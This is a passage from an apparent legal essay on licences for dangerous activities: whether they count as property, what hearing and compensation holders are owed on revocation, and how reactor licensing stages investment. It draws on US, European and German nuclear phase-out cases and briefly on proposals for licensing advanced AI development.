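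A licence can be irrevocable for a time without being property. A theatre ticket, for example, protects the spectator against the theatre that sold it. But a property right in land normally binds later owners, and English courts have generally held that a contractual licence does not.

Reliance can protect a licence holder even without a contract. In *Inwards v Baker* (1965), a father encouraged his son to build a bungalow on the father's land, and the son did so, largely at his own expense, and lived there for decades. The father's will left the land to other people, who tried to evict the son, but the Court of Appeal let him stay for as long as he wished. Under this doctrine, called *estoppel*, an owner who encourages someone to spend money relying on a permission may lose the power to withdraw it, and here the owner's successors lost it too. Bentham would have recognised the reasoning,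 since the father had created the expectation himself. But courts are much more reluctant to apply estoppel to public authorities, which hold their powers for the benefit of everyone.

### Reich's new property

The best-known argument for giving state licences more protection is law professor Charles Reich's *The New Property* (1964). Reich observed that more and more Americans lived on wealth that the government handed out, including pensions, subsidies, contracts, broadcasting franchises and licences to practise a trade. A doctor's licence might be worth more to her than her house, but the law protected the house far better because it treated the licence as a privilege that the state could attach conditions to or take away.

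Reich thought that this made people dependent. He saw private property as marking out an area in which owners need not justify themselves to the majority. Land had once given many people that independence. If their livelihoods now depended on official permission, officials could threaten to withdraw it to control unrelated conduct. New York, for example, suspended the physician Edward Barsky's licence for six months after he was convicted of withholding an organisation's papers from a congressional committee investigating communism. Nobody had complained about his medical work, but the Supreme Court upheld the suspension in 1954.

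Reich proposed limiting the conditions that officials could impose, requiring fair procedures, and presuming that a professional would keep her licence. He would have punished most breaches with fines or other ordinary penalties and kept revocation as a last resort. If public policy required the state to revoke the licence of someone who had done nothing wrong, he suggested that compensation might be appropriate, since one person should not bear the whole cost of a measure that benefits the community.

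That suggestion would cover a careful reactor operator whose licence the regulator revokes because of a new discovery about the danger, but it fits the operator less well than the doctor. Reich was worried about individuals whom the state could force to obey by threatening their livelihoods, and a large company with many investors is rarely in that position. The reactor may also endanger its neighbours however well the company behaves, whereas a doctor who loses her licence over her politics has done nothing to endanger her patients. Reich's argument against irrelevant conditions applies to both, but his case for secure tenure is much stronger for the doctor.

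### Property without a thing

Reich argued that licences deserve the protection of property, whereas Essert argues that many of them are property, or come close to it. When he wrote in 2014, a fishing licence on Canada's east coast could be worth more than $150,000, and a New York taxi medallion, the metal plate that authorises a yellow cab, more than $1 million. People borrow against such licences and fight over them in divorces.

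One objection to treating a fishing licence as property is that it is not a right to any particular fish. Several theorists hold that property consists of rights to things, and Simon Douglas and Ben McFarlane defend a strict version on which only physical things count. They point out that a neighbour whose new garage shades your lemon tree does you no legal wrong, although he has interfered with your use of your garden. They conclude that an owner's right must be a right that others keep off the thing itself. Essert answers that this does not follow, because others might owe an owner many duties besides keeping off the thing and not interfering with its use.

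Essert illustrates this with an imaginary "Ideal Licence", by which a city gives one person the sole right to run taxis. She may sue anybody else who drives one, let others drive under her authority, and sell the whole right to whomever she likes. Essert thinks that she plainly has property. Her right has the same form as a landowner's, since each can forbid everyone else to do something without permission, whether driving a taxi or entering a field. He concludes that a property right is a transferable right against everyone else that they not do a certain act without the owner's permission. He adds that angels with no use for physical objects could still own the exclusive right to dance a waltz.

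Henry Smith's version of the rights-to-things view is harder to refute. Smith argues that property binds strangers who never agreed to anything, so its duties must be easy to understand. The law therefore bundles many detailed rights into a simple package, such as a field, and requires everyone to keep out. He accepts that a "thing" can be an intangible package. Essert replies that "do not drive a taxi" is about as easy to understand as "do not enter the field". He also suspects that Smith's argument is circular. Smith justifies property by our interest in using things, but that explains little if property law decides what a thing is.

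Essert seems right that a licence *can* be property, but real licences differ from his Ideal Licence. Most have many holders, who usually cannot sue an unlicensed competitor or let others act under their licence. He suggests that the government might hold its power to act against unlicensed drivers in trust for licensed ones, but this is strained because a regulator usually pursues unlicensed drivers to protect passengers. The Ideal Licence is more useful as a standard of comparison. A reactor licence falls well short of it because it is nonexclusive and the company cannot transfer it without the regulator's consent.

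Courts also give different answers for different purposes. In *Saulnier v Royal Bank of Canada* (2008), which Essert cites, the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether a bankrupt fisherman's licences should go to his creditors. The court held that the licences were property under the bankruptcy statute, partly because a licence to fish carries with it ownership of the catch, much as Vaughan's hunter owned the deer. But the fisheries minister kept wide discretion over renewing them, so the ruling gave the fisherman no more protection against the state.

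### How Congress kept the airwaves

A legislature can try to prevent a licence from becoming property by ruling out ownership in the statute. The U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2014), which dates from the Communications Act of 1934, provides for the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods. Under this provision, no licence creates any right beyond its "terms, conditions, and periods". Congress took the wording almost unchanged from the U.S. Code's *Radio Act of 1927* (1927).

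Congress backed this declaration with rules covering most of the ways a licence might become property. Applicants must waive any claim to a frequency, as against the government's regulatory power, based on having used it before. A holder may transfer a licence only if the Federal Communications Commission finds that the transfer serves the public interest. The Commission may modify a licence in the public interest and may revoke one on grounds much like those for reactor licences. Broadcasting licences originally lasted at most three years and now last at most eight.

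The Supreme Court's best-known reading of these rules came in *Federal Communications Commission v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). Sanders Brothers ran a station in East Dubuque, Illinois, at a loss. When a newspaper across the Mississippi in Dubuque, Iowa, applied to open another, Sanders Brothers objected that the area had too little advertising revenue and talent for both. The Commission approved the newspaper's station anyway. Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, held that the Commission did not have to treat economic injury to an existing station as a separate reason for refusing a new one. He wrote that under the Act a licence was to give nobody "anything in the nature of a property right". Because licences were short and the Commission could revoke them or decline to renew them, the channels remained open to someone who might serve listeners better.

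Roberts nevertheless allowed Sanders Brothers to appeal. Congress had given a right of appeal to anyone whose interests a licensing decision harmed, and he thought a rival who stood to lose money might be the only person with enough reason to point out the Commission's legal mistakes. So a licence holder may be able to challenge a regulator in court without having a property right that the regulator must respect.

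Congress took a similar approach with ranchers. Under the Taylor Grazing Act, a permit to graze livestock on federal land creates no "right, title, interest, or estate" in the land. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Fuller* (1973) that this wording showed Congress intended the permit to create no compensable property in the land. Clear wording like this seems to work quite well in court, at least when the claim is against the authority that issued the permission.

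### Trading, renewal and debt

It works less well in the market. Roberts had assumed that the Commission would keep channels open for better users, but the Commission came to treat a good record as a reason to renew. In 1996 Congress stopped it from comparing a broadcaster with rival applicants at renewal. The rules on transfer also changed in practice. The Commission must approve every sale, but under the statute it does not consider whether someone else would use the licence better than the proposed buyer. In 1988 it allowed the holder of an authorisation to sell it at a profit before anyone had built the station.

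According to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*, the satellite and wireless company Dish sold $40 billion worth of spectrum licences to AT&T and SpaceX, and a federal judge then released it from its promise to run a nationwide 5G network. Buyers would hardly pay that much if they expected the Commission to reassign the frequencies when the licences expired. One legal treatise concludes that the United States has privatised spectrum and created "de facto property rights" without anyone using those politically delicate terms.

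Borrowing makes licences even harder to take away. The Commission long refused to let broadcasters pledge their licences to lenders, arguing that a station controlled by a creditor could not answer properly to the public. In the 1990s, however, American bankruptcy courts let lenders secure their loans on the *proceeds* of selling a licence. A lender with such a claim cannot seize the station's frequency, but it loses money if the Commission revokes the licence, so it has a reason to oppose revocation even if the broadcaster has behaved badly.

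Taxi medallions show what can happen when licences are bought and sold like property. New York originally issued them for very little. Reich noted in 1964 that they sold for over $20,000, and by the time of Essert's article the price had risen about fiftyfold. Many drivers borrowed heavily to buy one. Then companies such as Uber offered rides in cars without medallions, medallion prices collapsed, and drivers owed far more than their medallions were worth.

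They had little legal ground for complaint. When Chicago's taxi owners sued over similar competition, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a medallion gives its owner the right to operate a taxi but not to be free of competitors, which is close to what Roberts had told Sanders Brothers. But in 2021, after protests and a hunger strike by drivers, New York agreed to guarantee restructured loans for many medallion owners, taking on part of a loss that no court had ordered it to cover. If a government lets people mortgage their homes to buy its licences, it may be politically unable to let those licences become worthless.

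### What pushes a licence towards property

A pending American case puts most of these points in dispute. In April 2020 the Commission allowed a company called Ligado to offer wireless services on certain frequencies, although other federal agencies had objected for years that the signals might interfere with GPS. Ligado had to coordinate with those agencies before starting, and it never launched the service. In 2023 it sued the United States for taking its property, alleging that the Defense Department was using the frequencies itself and that officials had refused to cooperate.

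The trial court accepted in 2024 that Ligado could have a property right against the Defense Department even if it had none against the Commission or Congress. That is possible because an immunity can hold against some parties and not others. But in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (2026), Judge Taranto, writing for the appeals court, set that ruling aside and sent the case back without deciding whether the licence was property. He thought both sides had argued too generally. Ligado brought a new claim in September, this time for $50 billion (Neenan, 2026, *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department*). The Justice Department has since asked the judge to dismiss the case (Neenan, 2026, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*).

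American courts look for several marks of property, including the power to transfer a right and the power to exclude others. In 2002 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that a swordfishing permit was not property, partly because the fisherman could not sell it. Three years later it held that transferable peanut quotas were property, but that Congress owed the holders nothing for ending the scheme. Transferability also strengthens the practical case for treating a licence as property. A buyer has paid the market price, often to someone who got the licence cheaply, so revocation hurts a person who made no windfall.

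*Exclusivity* is hard to establish. Ligado repeatedly called its licence exclusive, but Taranto pointed out that this might mean only that the Commission had licensed nobody else so far. A patent expressly gives its owner a right to exclude, whereas the Communications Act provides for a right to use. The ban on unlicensed broadcasting does not apply to the federal government, and the President has separate authority to assign frequencies to federal users. If the Defense Department needs no licence from the Commission, Ligado may never have had a right to exclude it.

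Taranto also left open whether *expected renewal* can create property when the licence itself provides for none. The 1934 Act counts against this, because it rules out rights beyond the licence's terms and period. If a court ignored that wording, any legislature would find it very difficult to offer genuinely temporary permission. Yet a holder who has watched the Commission renew good licensees for decades is not foolish to plan on another renewal. An authority that wants to remain free to refuse renewals has to refuse some, or at least examine each one seriously, while holders still believe it might refuse.

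The last feature is *reliance*. The industry association USTelecom (2025) told the appeals court that telecommunications companies invest heavily because they rely on their right to use spectrum. That is a good reason for Congress to offer secure licences, but a weaker reason for a court to find that Congress has already done so. If reliance were enough, a company could turn a revocable licence into property by spending enough money under it. Estoppel avoids this problem in cases like the bungalow, because the owner must have encouraged the expectation. But licensing authorities often encourage it too. A state that licenses a reactor for forty years wants the company to spend billions on building it, even though the state reserves the power to shut it down.

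## What is a licence holder owed when the licence is taken away?

Ligado wants money from the government, so its case depends on whether its licence was property that the government could take. A holder who asks only for a fair hearing has an easier task. The US Constitution forbids government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and American judges define property more broadly there than in compensation cases. A holder can therefore have the right to contest the removal of a licence even when its loss would not be compensated.

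### Hearings before and after

The usual rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. In 1968 a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000 for her injuries. Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident unless he put up enough money to cover the claim. Bell said he could not have avoided the accident, but the official refused to consider evidence about fault.

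Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, held that Georgia had to consider that evidence before it suspended the licence. He reasoned that once the state has issued a licence, people may come to need it to earn a living, and that whether the state calls it a "right" or a "privilege" makes no difference. Reich had attacked the same distinction seven years earlier.

Bell's victory was narrow. Georgia only had to decide whether there was a reasonable possibility that a court would award the damages, not try the family's claim in full. The ruling also depended on Georgia's own law, which let a driver keep his licence or get it back if a court cleared him of liability. Brennan was willing to assume that the limited hearing would have been enough if fault had been irrelevant. He added that Georgia could have refused licences to all uninsured drivers.

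So the legislature chooses the grounds for revocation, and the Constitution entitles the holder to contest whether they are met. Suppose a regulator wants to revoke a reactor licence because of a new discovery about the danger, under a law that doesn't require the operator to be at fault. On Brennan's reasoning, the operator should be able to argue that the discovery is mistaken, but proving that it had run the plant carefully would not help.

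Brennan allowed an exception for emergencies, and the Court went well beyond it in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). John Barchi trained harness-racing horses in New York. In June 1976 one of his horses, Be Alert, finished second at Monticello Raceway, and a urine test then found a drug. Barchi said he was innocent and passed two lie-detector tests. The racing board still suspended his licence for fifteen days, under a rule that presumed a trainer had drugged the horse or failed to guard it unless he could show otherwise.

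The U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend Barchi, a horse trainer, for fifteen days before giving him a hearing. The state needed only probable cause to believe that someone had drugged his horse and that he had at least been negligent. The testing official's word was enough at that stage, although nobody had cross-examined the official and the result might have been wrong. But New York law set no deadline for the later hearing, and it gave the board up to thirty days after the hearing to decide. The Court held that Barchi's suspension was unconstitutional because a trainer could easily serve the full fifteen days before anyone tested the evidence against him.

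New York's interest was in protecting the public from fraud and keeping racing honest. If that justifies suspending a licence before a hearing, a regulator with expert evidence that a medicine or an aircraft might kill people should have little trouble justifying the same. A prompt hearing afterwards may be harder to provide. A laboratory can repeat a urine test in days, but engineers may argue for months about whether the steel in a reactor vessel has become brittle, while the company loses money.

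Courts now use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process someone is owed. They consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how far extra safeguards would help, and how much those safeguards would burden the state. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court used this test to uphold a revocation without a prior hearing. Illinois had revoked a truck driver's licence because of his record of traffic offences. He was entitled to immediate written notice, and if he asked for a full hearing, the state had twenty days to schedule one for the earliest practical date. A hearing beforehand would have added little, since courts had already convicted him of the offences. Two years later, in *Mackey v. Montrym*, five of the nine justices upheld immediate licence suspensions for drivers who refused a breath test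 on arrest, stressing the "acute safety hazard" of drunk driving.

These decisions leave *Bell* weaker than it first appears. They also give legislatures some control over how quickly a regulator can act, through the grounds they set for revocation. There is little to argue about in advance if the ground is a recorded event, such as a third failed inspection, but a great deal if the ground is that a plant is no longer safe enough overall.

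A holder can claim a hearing only if the law gives the holder more than a hope of keeping the licence. Barchi had a protected interest because New York could suspend him only on proof that someone had drugged the horse and that he had been at least negligent. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), David Roth, a teacher at a Wisconsin state university, had no such interest because his one-year contract had run out and the university had promised him nothing beyond it. A legislature that lists the grounds for revocation therefore gives holders a constitutional claim to a hearing on whether those grounds are met. The legislature could largely avoid this by letting the regulator revoke the licence at will, but few companies would build a reactor on those terms.

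### Warnings and renewals

Federal licence holders also get a chance to correct violations, which the Constitution does not guarantee. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, provides this protection and governs most federal agencies. Before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, an agency must tell the holder in writing which "facts or conduct" may justify doing so, then give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. For example, *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, gives holders of explosives licences fifteen days to respond.

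An agency may skip the warning and the chance to comply if the holder broke the law wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Read literally, the word "interest" could cover almost any case. But the agency must still hold a hearing if the Constitution or another statute requires one.

A chance to comply helps a company that has let its records lapse or failed to replace a valve. It helps much less when a company has obeyed every rule but its design turns out to be dangerous, because the only fix may be to rebuild the plant. The safety exception is also most likely to apply in that case.

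Under the same section of the Code, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the licence does not expire until the agency makes its final decision. Fixed terms therefore protect the public less than they seem to, because a regulator that takes three years to consider a renewal gives the holder three more years of operation. Congress can exempt a licensing scheme from these rules, but the Code requires it to do so expressly.

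Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring companies to get federal approval to train advanced AI models, release their weights or offer access to them online. They think courts are unlikely to find that a developer has a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet. But they warn that money already spent on design could encourage developers to claim one, and they advise Congress to state exactly when an entitlement begins. Drawing on *Roth*, they suggest licences that lapse unless the holder renews them in time, so that no developer acquires an indefinite entitlement.

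That is sensible advice, but the regulator would still have to decide on renewals. Under the general rule, a developer that applied on time could keep its model in service until the agency ruled on the application. Congress would have to write a different rule into the AI statute if it wanted licences to end on their expiry dates even while an application was pending.

Mark and Scher read *Bell* to mean that a court may require a hearing before the government ends an AI licence. They expect an exception when a model poses imminent danger, and they cite a 1908 decision that let Chicago seize diseased food without a hearing. They accept that the government would need evidence of an impending emergency. That could be hard to produce, since experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while a food inspector can usually tell when poultry has gone bad. *Barry v. Barchi* may suit a regulator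 better, because the Court did not require an emergency in that case. If a model failed a safety test at a competent government laboratory, the regulator might be able to treat the result as probable cause and suspend the licence, provided it could then arrange a hearing within days or weeks.

### Compensation in the United States

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The government clearly has to pay when it seizes a house to build a road. When it only restricts what an owner may do, courts usually consider the character of the action, its economic impact, and whether it upsets "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The last factor resembles Bentham's legitimate expectation, but American courts put more weight on the law in force when the owner invested.

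Pesticides must be registered with the Environmental Protection Agency before anyone may sell them in the United States, and applicants must submit test data. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on such data, sued because the Agency could use the data when considering rivals' applications and could disclose much of it to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the data could be property, as trade secrets, but held that Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted the data.

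From October 1978 the statute set out how the Agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto submitted data after that date knowing this, in exchange for the economic advantages of registration, so using or disclosing the data as the statute allowed was not a taking. Before October 1972 the statute had no provision on use or disclosure, and the Court held that a company in a heavily regulated and controversial industry could not treat that absence as a promise of confidentiality. Between those dates, however, Congress explicitly guaranteed that the Agency would keep trade secrets confidential. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking, unless the statute's arbitration scheme compensated Monsanto adequately.

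Monsanto had not lost a registration, and the Court did not decide what it would be owed if it had. But the Court's reasoning favours a state that makes its licences clearly revocable, since a company that accepts a licence on those terms would struggle to argue that it reasonably expected to keep it. The company's claim might not be much stronger even if the statute said nothing about revocation.

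Taken to its limit, this reasoning would let the government avoid ever paying compensation by writing the right conditions into its licences, a problem that Bentham's argument also faced. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court limited it. Under a scheme meant to stabilise the raisin market, a government committee could demand part of each grower's crop without paying for it, and one year it demanded 47 per cent. The Horne family refused to hand over any raisins, and the government fined them about $680,000. The government argued that they had accepted the condition by choosing to sell raisins, much as Monsanto had chosen to register pesticides, and that they could plant other crops.

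In an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, the U.S. Supreme Court held that selling one's own produce is not a government benefit in the way that "a permit to sell hazardous chemicals" is. Roberts added that raisins are "a healthy snack". A post on *The Volokh Conspiracy*, a law blog hosted by Reason, joked about the line but defended it as legally sound, arguing that the government may have a stronger case for destroying property rights when public health is at serious risk.

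In Hart's terms, a pesticide seller needs an exception to a general ban, whereas a raisin grower does not. If only the form of the law mattered, Congress could avoid *Horne* by banning raisin sales and then licensing them. The Court's mention of hazardous chemicals suggests that the ban must also address a real danger, though the Court did not explain how much danger is enough.

*Horne* also helps to explain why Congress pays a reactor owner for taking over the plant but not for revoking the licence. The raisin committee acquired ownership of the crop, and the Court held that the government must always pay when it appropriates property in this way. The Hornes conceded that a ban on selling raisins would not automatically have been a taking, even though it might have cost them as much. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, found this combination of views "baffling".

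The distinction between closing a plant and taking it over is hard to justify from the owner's side. An owner who loses a $1 billion plant is no better off if the state closes it than if the state runs it. The better argument for the distinction is that a government that could take electricity or raisins without paying would be tempted to do so whenever it was short of money. Closing a dangerous plant brings in no revenue, so there is less reason to suspect the government's motives.

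The American case closest to a revoked reactor licence concerns a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Allied-General Nuclear Services built it, with the government's encouragement, to recover uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, fearing that trade in plutonium would help other countries build nuclear weapons. The company had a construction permit but never received an operating licence. It sued for $500 million in the U.S. Claims Court, claiming that the government had taken its property (*Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*).

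It got nothing, because the trial court ruled for the government and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit affirmed on 24 February 1988, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988). The appeals court reasoned that nobody has a protected right, against reasonable regulation, to use property in a way that endangers the public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Another company had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, according to the Federal Circuit's *NL Industries, Inc., Plaintiff-appellant, v. the United States, Defendant-appellee* (1988). The change of policy made the fleet useless, and that company also lost its case.

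The result seems harsh, because no inspector had found a defect at Barnwell and the risk that worried Carter was mainly one of foreign policy. Bentham would surely have paid the company something, since the government had encouraged it to build. The decision suggests that American courts will give the holder of a revocable licence very little for its sunk investment if the state can point to a danger.

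### A restaurant in Helsingborg

European courts accept more readily that losing a licence interferes with property, but they do not necessarily award more money for it. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the peaceful enjoyment of "possessions" and entitles people to have a court decide disputes about their civil rights. The European Court of Human Rights applied both rules in *Tre Traktörer AB v. Sweden* (1989).

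The company Tre Traktörer ran a restaurant called Le Cardinal in Helsingborg. In 1983 the county authority revoked its licence to serve alcohol, with immediate effect, after finding discrepancies in its accounts of alcohol sales. The restaurant closed. Sweden argued that the licence was not a possession. The Court replied that the company's economic interests in running the restaurant were possessions, and that the licence was one of the main conditions of the business. Losing it had reduced the restaurant's goodwill and value.

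But the Court treated the revocation as a control on the use of property, not a deprivation, because the company still had its lease and other assets. A state may impose such controls in the general interest if it strikes a fair balance between the interests of the public and the owner. The judges thought the measure severe, but they gave Sweden wide latitude over its policy against alcohol abuse and found no breach of the right to property.

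The company did win on procedure. It could challenge the revocation only before other administrative authorities, not in a Swedish court, so Sweden had violated the company's right to a court. As in Barchi's case, the state could take the licence away but had to give the holder a proper opportunity to challenge the decision.

### The German nuclear phase-out

The dispute over compensation has gone further in Germany than in any other country. German reactor licences originally had no expiry date. In 2000 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear power, and parliament put the agreement into law in 2002. The law allotted each plant an amount of electricity it could still produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. Once a plant had used up its allotment, its permission to produce power ended. A company could transfer allotments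 between plants, so it could close an old reactor early and run a newer one for longer.

The allotments included a special one for RWE of 107 terawatt-hours, which it could produce at other plants. In return, RWE dropped a suit for damages against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The suit concerned its plant at Mülheim-Kärlich, which had run for only about a year and had a licence annulled by a court.

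In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government reversed course. Parliament granted additional volumes that would have extended the plants' lives by twelve years on average. In March 2011, three months after the extension took effect, an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Parliament withdrew the additional volumes that summer and set a fixed closing date for every reactor. Eight plants immediately lost their permission to operate, and the last were to close by the end of 2022.

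The government had already stopped the oldest reactors in March, under a three-month moratorium. RWE challenged the order for its plant at Biblis. In 2013 the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled the order unlawful, partly because the authorities had not given RWE a hearing beforehand. E.ON did not challenge the orders to shut down its reactors in time, and a court later refused it damages for that reason.

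E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law before the Federal Constitutional Court, which decided the case on 6 December 2016. The judges held that a reactor licence is not itself property. It lifts a prohibition that the state imposed because of the danger, whereas the claims against the state that German law protects as property are ones people earn by their own contributions. But the companies owned their plants, and ownership includes using a plant in the ways the law permits. The allotted volumes measured that permitted use, so they shared in the plants' protection as property.

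The Court also held that the law was not an expropriation, which would always have required compensation. It reasoned that the state expropriates property only when it acquires that property for itself or someone else, and here it had only stopped the owners from using their plants. Chief Justice Roberts had drawn a similar distinction in *Horne* the year before. But German judges must still ask whether a restriction on property is proportionate, and a law can fail that test if it imposes a heavy loss without payment or other relief.

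The judges upheld most of the 2011 law. They gave parliament wide freedom over a technology that could cause extreme harm. They accepted that parliament could react to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors, because a legislature may reassess how much risk the public should bear. They also held that parliament could withdraw the additional volumes of 2010 without compensation. Parliament had granted these volumes for reasons of energy policy, and the companies had not earned them and could not safely rely on them in such a contested field.

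The 2002 volumes were different because they came from a settlement in which the companies had accepted the end of nuclear power. E.ON and the fourth operator, EnBW, could use their volumes before the fixed closing dates, but RWE and Vattenfall could not use all of theirs in their own plants. Part of RWE's surplus came from the Mülheim-Kärlich allotment, which it had received in return for giving up a lawsuit. The Court held that leaving RWE and Vattenfall with unusable volumes and no adequate relief was disproportionate and treated them worse than their competitors.

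Parliament also had to compensate companies for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension that became worthless when it was withdrawn. This covered only investments made between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag passed the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced the moratorium to the state authorities, because the companies were entitled to rely on the extension only during that period. They could recover what they had spent, but not the profits they had hoped to make.

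The companies waited years for payment. The Constitutional Court gave parliament until the end of June 2018 to repair the law, and parliament passed an amendment that summer. Vattenfall challenged it, and in 2020 the Court held that the amendment had never come into force because the European Commission had not given the confirmation it required. The judges also criticised a requirement that the companies first try to sell their unused volumes, because the companies could not know what terms they would have to accept.

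In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.43 billion in a settlement. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. The companies dropped their legal actions, including an international arbitration in which Vattenfall claimed more than €4 billion.

The uncompensated loss was far larger. The government paid about €33 for each megawatt-hour that the companies could no longer produce from their 2002 allotments. At the same rate, compensation for the roughly 1,800 terawatt-hours granted in 2010 and later withdrawn would have cost about €60 billion. That figure overstates their value, because much of the electricity would not have been produced for decades, but it shows how much money depended on the judges' view that those volumes were a political gift.

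### What revocability excuses

Judges in the United States and Europe let a state end a dangerous activity without compensating the licence holder for lost future profits. The state also need not prove that the holder did anything wrong unless the law requires it. This gives the state most of what it wants from a revocable licence, but it still cannot revoke the licence for any purpose it likes. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that government may not withhold a benefit to punish lawful speech, even if nobody has a right to that benefit. A doctor in Edward Barsky's position would have a stronger case today if she could show that officials suspended her licence because of her politics.

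The state can also make a revocable licence expensive to revoke through later promises. Congress exposed itself to Monsanto's claim by guaranteeing confidentiality in 1972, and Germany had to pay for wasted investments because it had extended the reactors' lives a few months before it reversed the decision. A government that keeps its licences revocable but reassures companies whenever they ask is likely to owe them compensation as if they held entitlements.

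A legislature can specify in advance that compensation depends on why the licence ended. Under a section of the German Atomic Energy Act that long predates the phase-out, an authority that revokes a reactor licence must normally pay reasonable compensation, up to the amount the holder has spent. It owes nothing if the holder gave grounds for the revocation, or if the plant itself has since come to pose a serious danger. If the United States had a similar rule, a company that lost its licence because of a new president's foreign policy could at least recover its costs, but the owner of a reactor with a cracked vessel would get nothing.

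Making compensation depend on whether a licence is revoked for danger or for a change of policy seems fairer than either Bentham's nearly universal indemnity or the result in *Allied-General*. It would also make some governments hesitate before changing policy for trivial reasons. Its weakness is that the authority gives the reason for revoking, and saves money if that reason is danger. After Fukushima, German politicians spoke constantly about safety, although the accident had revealed no new fault in their own reactors. The hearing would therefore have to settle whether the stated danger was the real reason, and holders would have a strong motive to contest it.

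## How do licensing regimes for dangerous technologies work?

By the time a regulator holds a hearing to revoke a licence, it has judged an application, attached conditions, sent inspectors and perhaps amended the licence several times. The burden of proof usually shifts from the applicant to the regulator when the licence takes effect, and how American law handles this shift varies by technology. Reactor builders may have to prove their case in stages, some drug companies may start selling before they finish proving theirs, and aviation law divides permission among several certificates.

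### Building at one's own risk

Under the older American route, a company that wants to run a reactor must get a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), build the plant, and then apply for an operating licence. The construction permit has a completion date and expires if the company misses it, unless the company shows good cause for an extension.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much a company must prove before it builds a reactor. The company planned to build a fast breeder reactor, a new type that produces more fuel than it consumes, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, issued a provisional construction permit in August 1956, although its own advisory committee on reactor safety had been noncommittal at best about whether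 the reactor would be safe to run. Three labour unions objected to the permit.

After long hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. It admitted that it could not yet make a definitive finding about this particular reactor, and said it would require more evidence before letting the company switch it on. The unions argued that the definitive finding had to come before construction, and an appeals court agreed.

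The Supreme Court sided with the Atomic Energy Commission. Justice Brennan, who wrote *Bell v. Burson* ten years later, reasoned that reactor designs were changing fast and that engineers might solve some problems during construction. The permit gave the company no claim to an operating licence, so it was building "at its own risk" and could lose its entire investment. Industry witnesses had told Congress in 1954 that this would be unfair to investors, but Congress left the bill unchanged. Even with an operating licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each step.

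The unions feared that the regulator would not dare to refuse a licence after the company had spent a fortune. The government and the company conceded that the law forbade the regulator to consider the investment, and Brennan would not assume that the regulator would break the law. Justice Douglas dissented, writing that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", partly because no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. The appeals court had also predicted that the company would very probably get its operating licence if the permit stood.

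Douglas seems right that officials can be swayed by the investment even when the law forbids it and they leave it out of their written reasons. The company got permission to operate in 1963, and in 1966 some of the fuel melted after a loose metal plate blocked the coolant. The accident doesn't show that the investment influenced anyone, since a regulator under no such pressure might also have missed the fault.

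The two justices also disagreed about a congressional committee's statement that the Act required the regulator to grant an operating licence if the company built the plant as its permit specified. Brennan dismissed the statement as inadvertent. Douglas took it at face value and concluded that the regulator had to settle the safety question before granting the permit. His reasoning makes sense if the statement is accurate, because the more firmly a first permission commits the state to a second, the more the state should know before granting the first. On Brennan's reading, the state can grant the first permission on weaker evidence, but the public is protected only if the regulator is really willing to refuse the second.

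Postponing a question can also hurt the public when the regulator does take it seriously. New Hampshire wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to address a planned reactor's hot-water discharge before allowing construction. The First Circuit (1969), a federal appeals court, held that the Commission had no authority over this kind of pollution, but it sympathised with the state and warned that waiting until after heavy investment would force a choice between damaging the environment and giving up electricity that people needed.

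The combined licence, which Congress added to the Act in 1992, moves the main safety decision to before construction. This partly answers Douglas's objection, and investors like it because they face less risk of finishing a plant they can't run. But the regulator has to commit to a design when it knows less.

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed giving up its power to order changes to a certified reactor design on the grounds that they would make plants more standardised, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC would keep its other grounds for ordering changes. The proposal would also let companies do more work on a site before they have any permit, provided that the work has no safety significance. Companies would then have spent more money by the time the NRC first has to decide, which would add to the pressure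 on it to approve.

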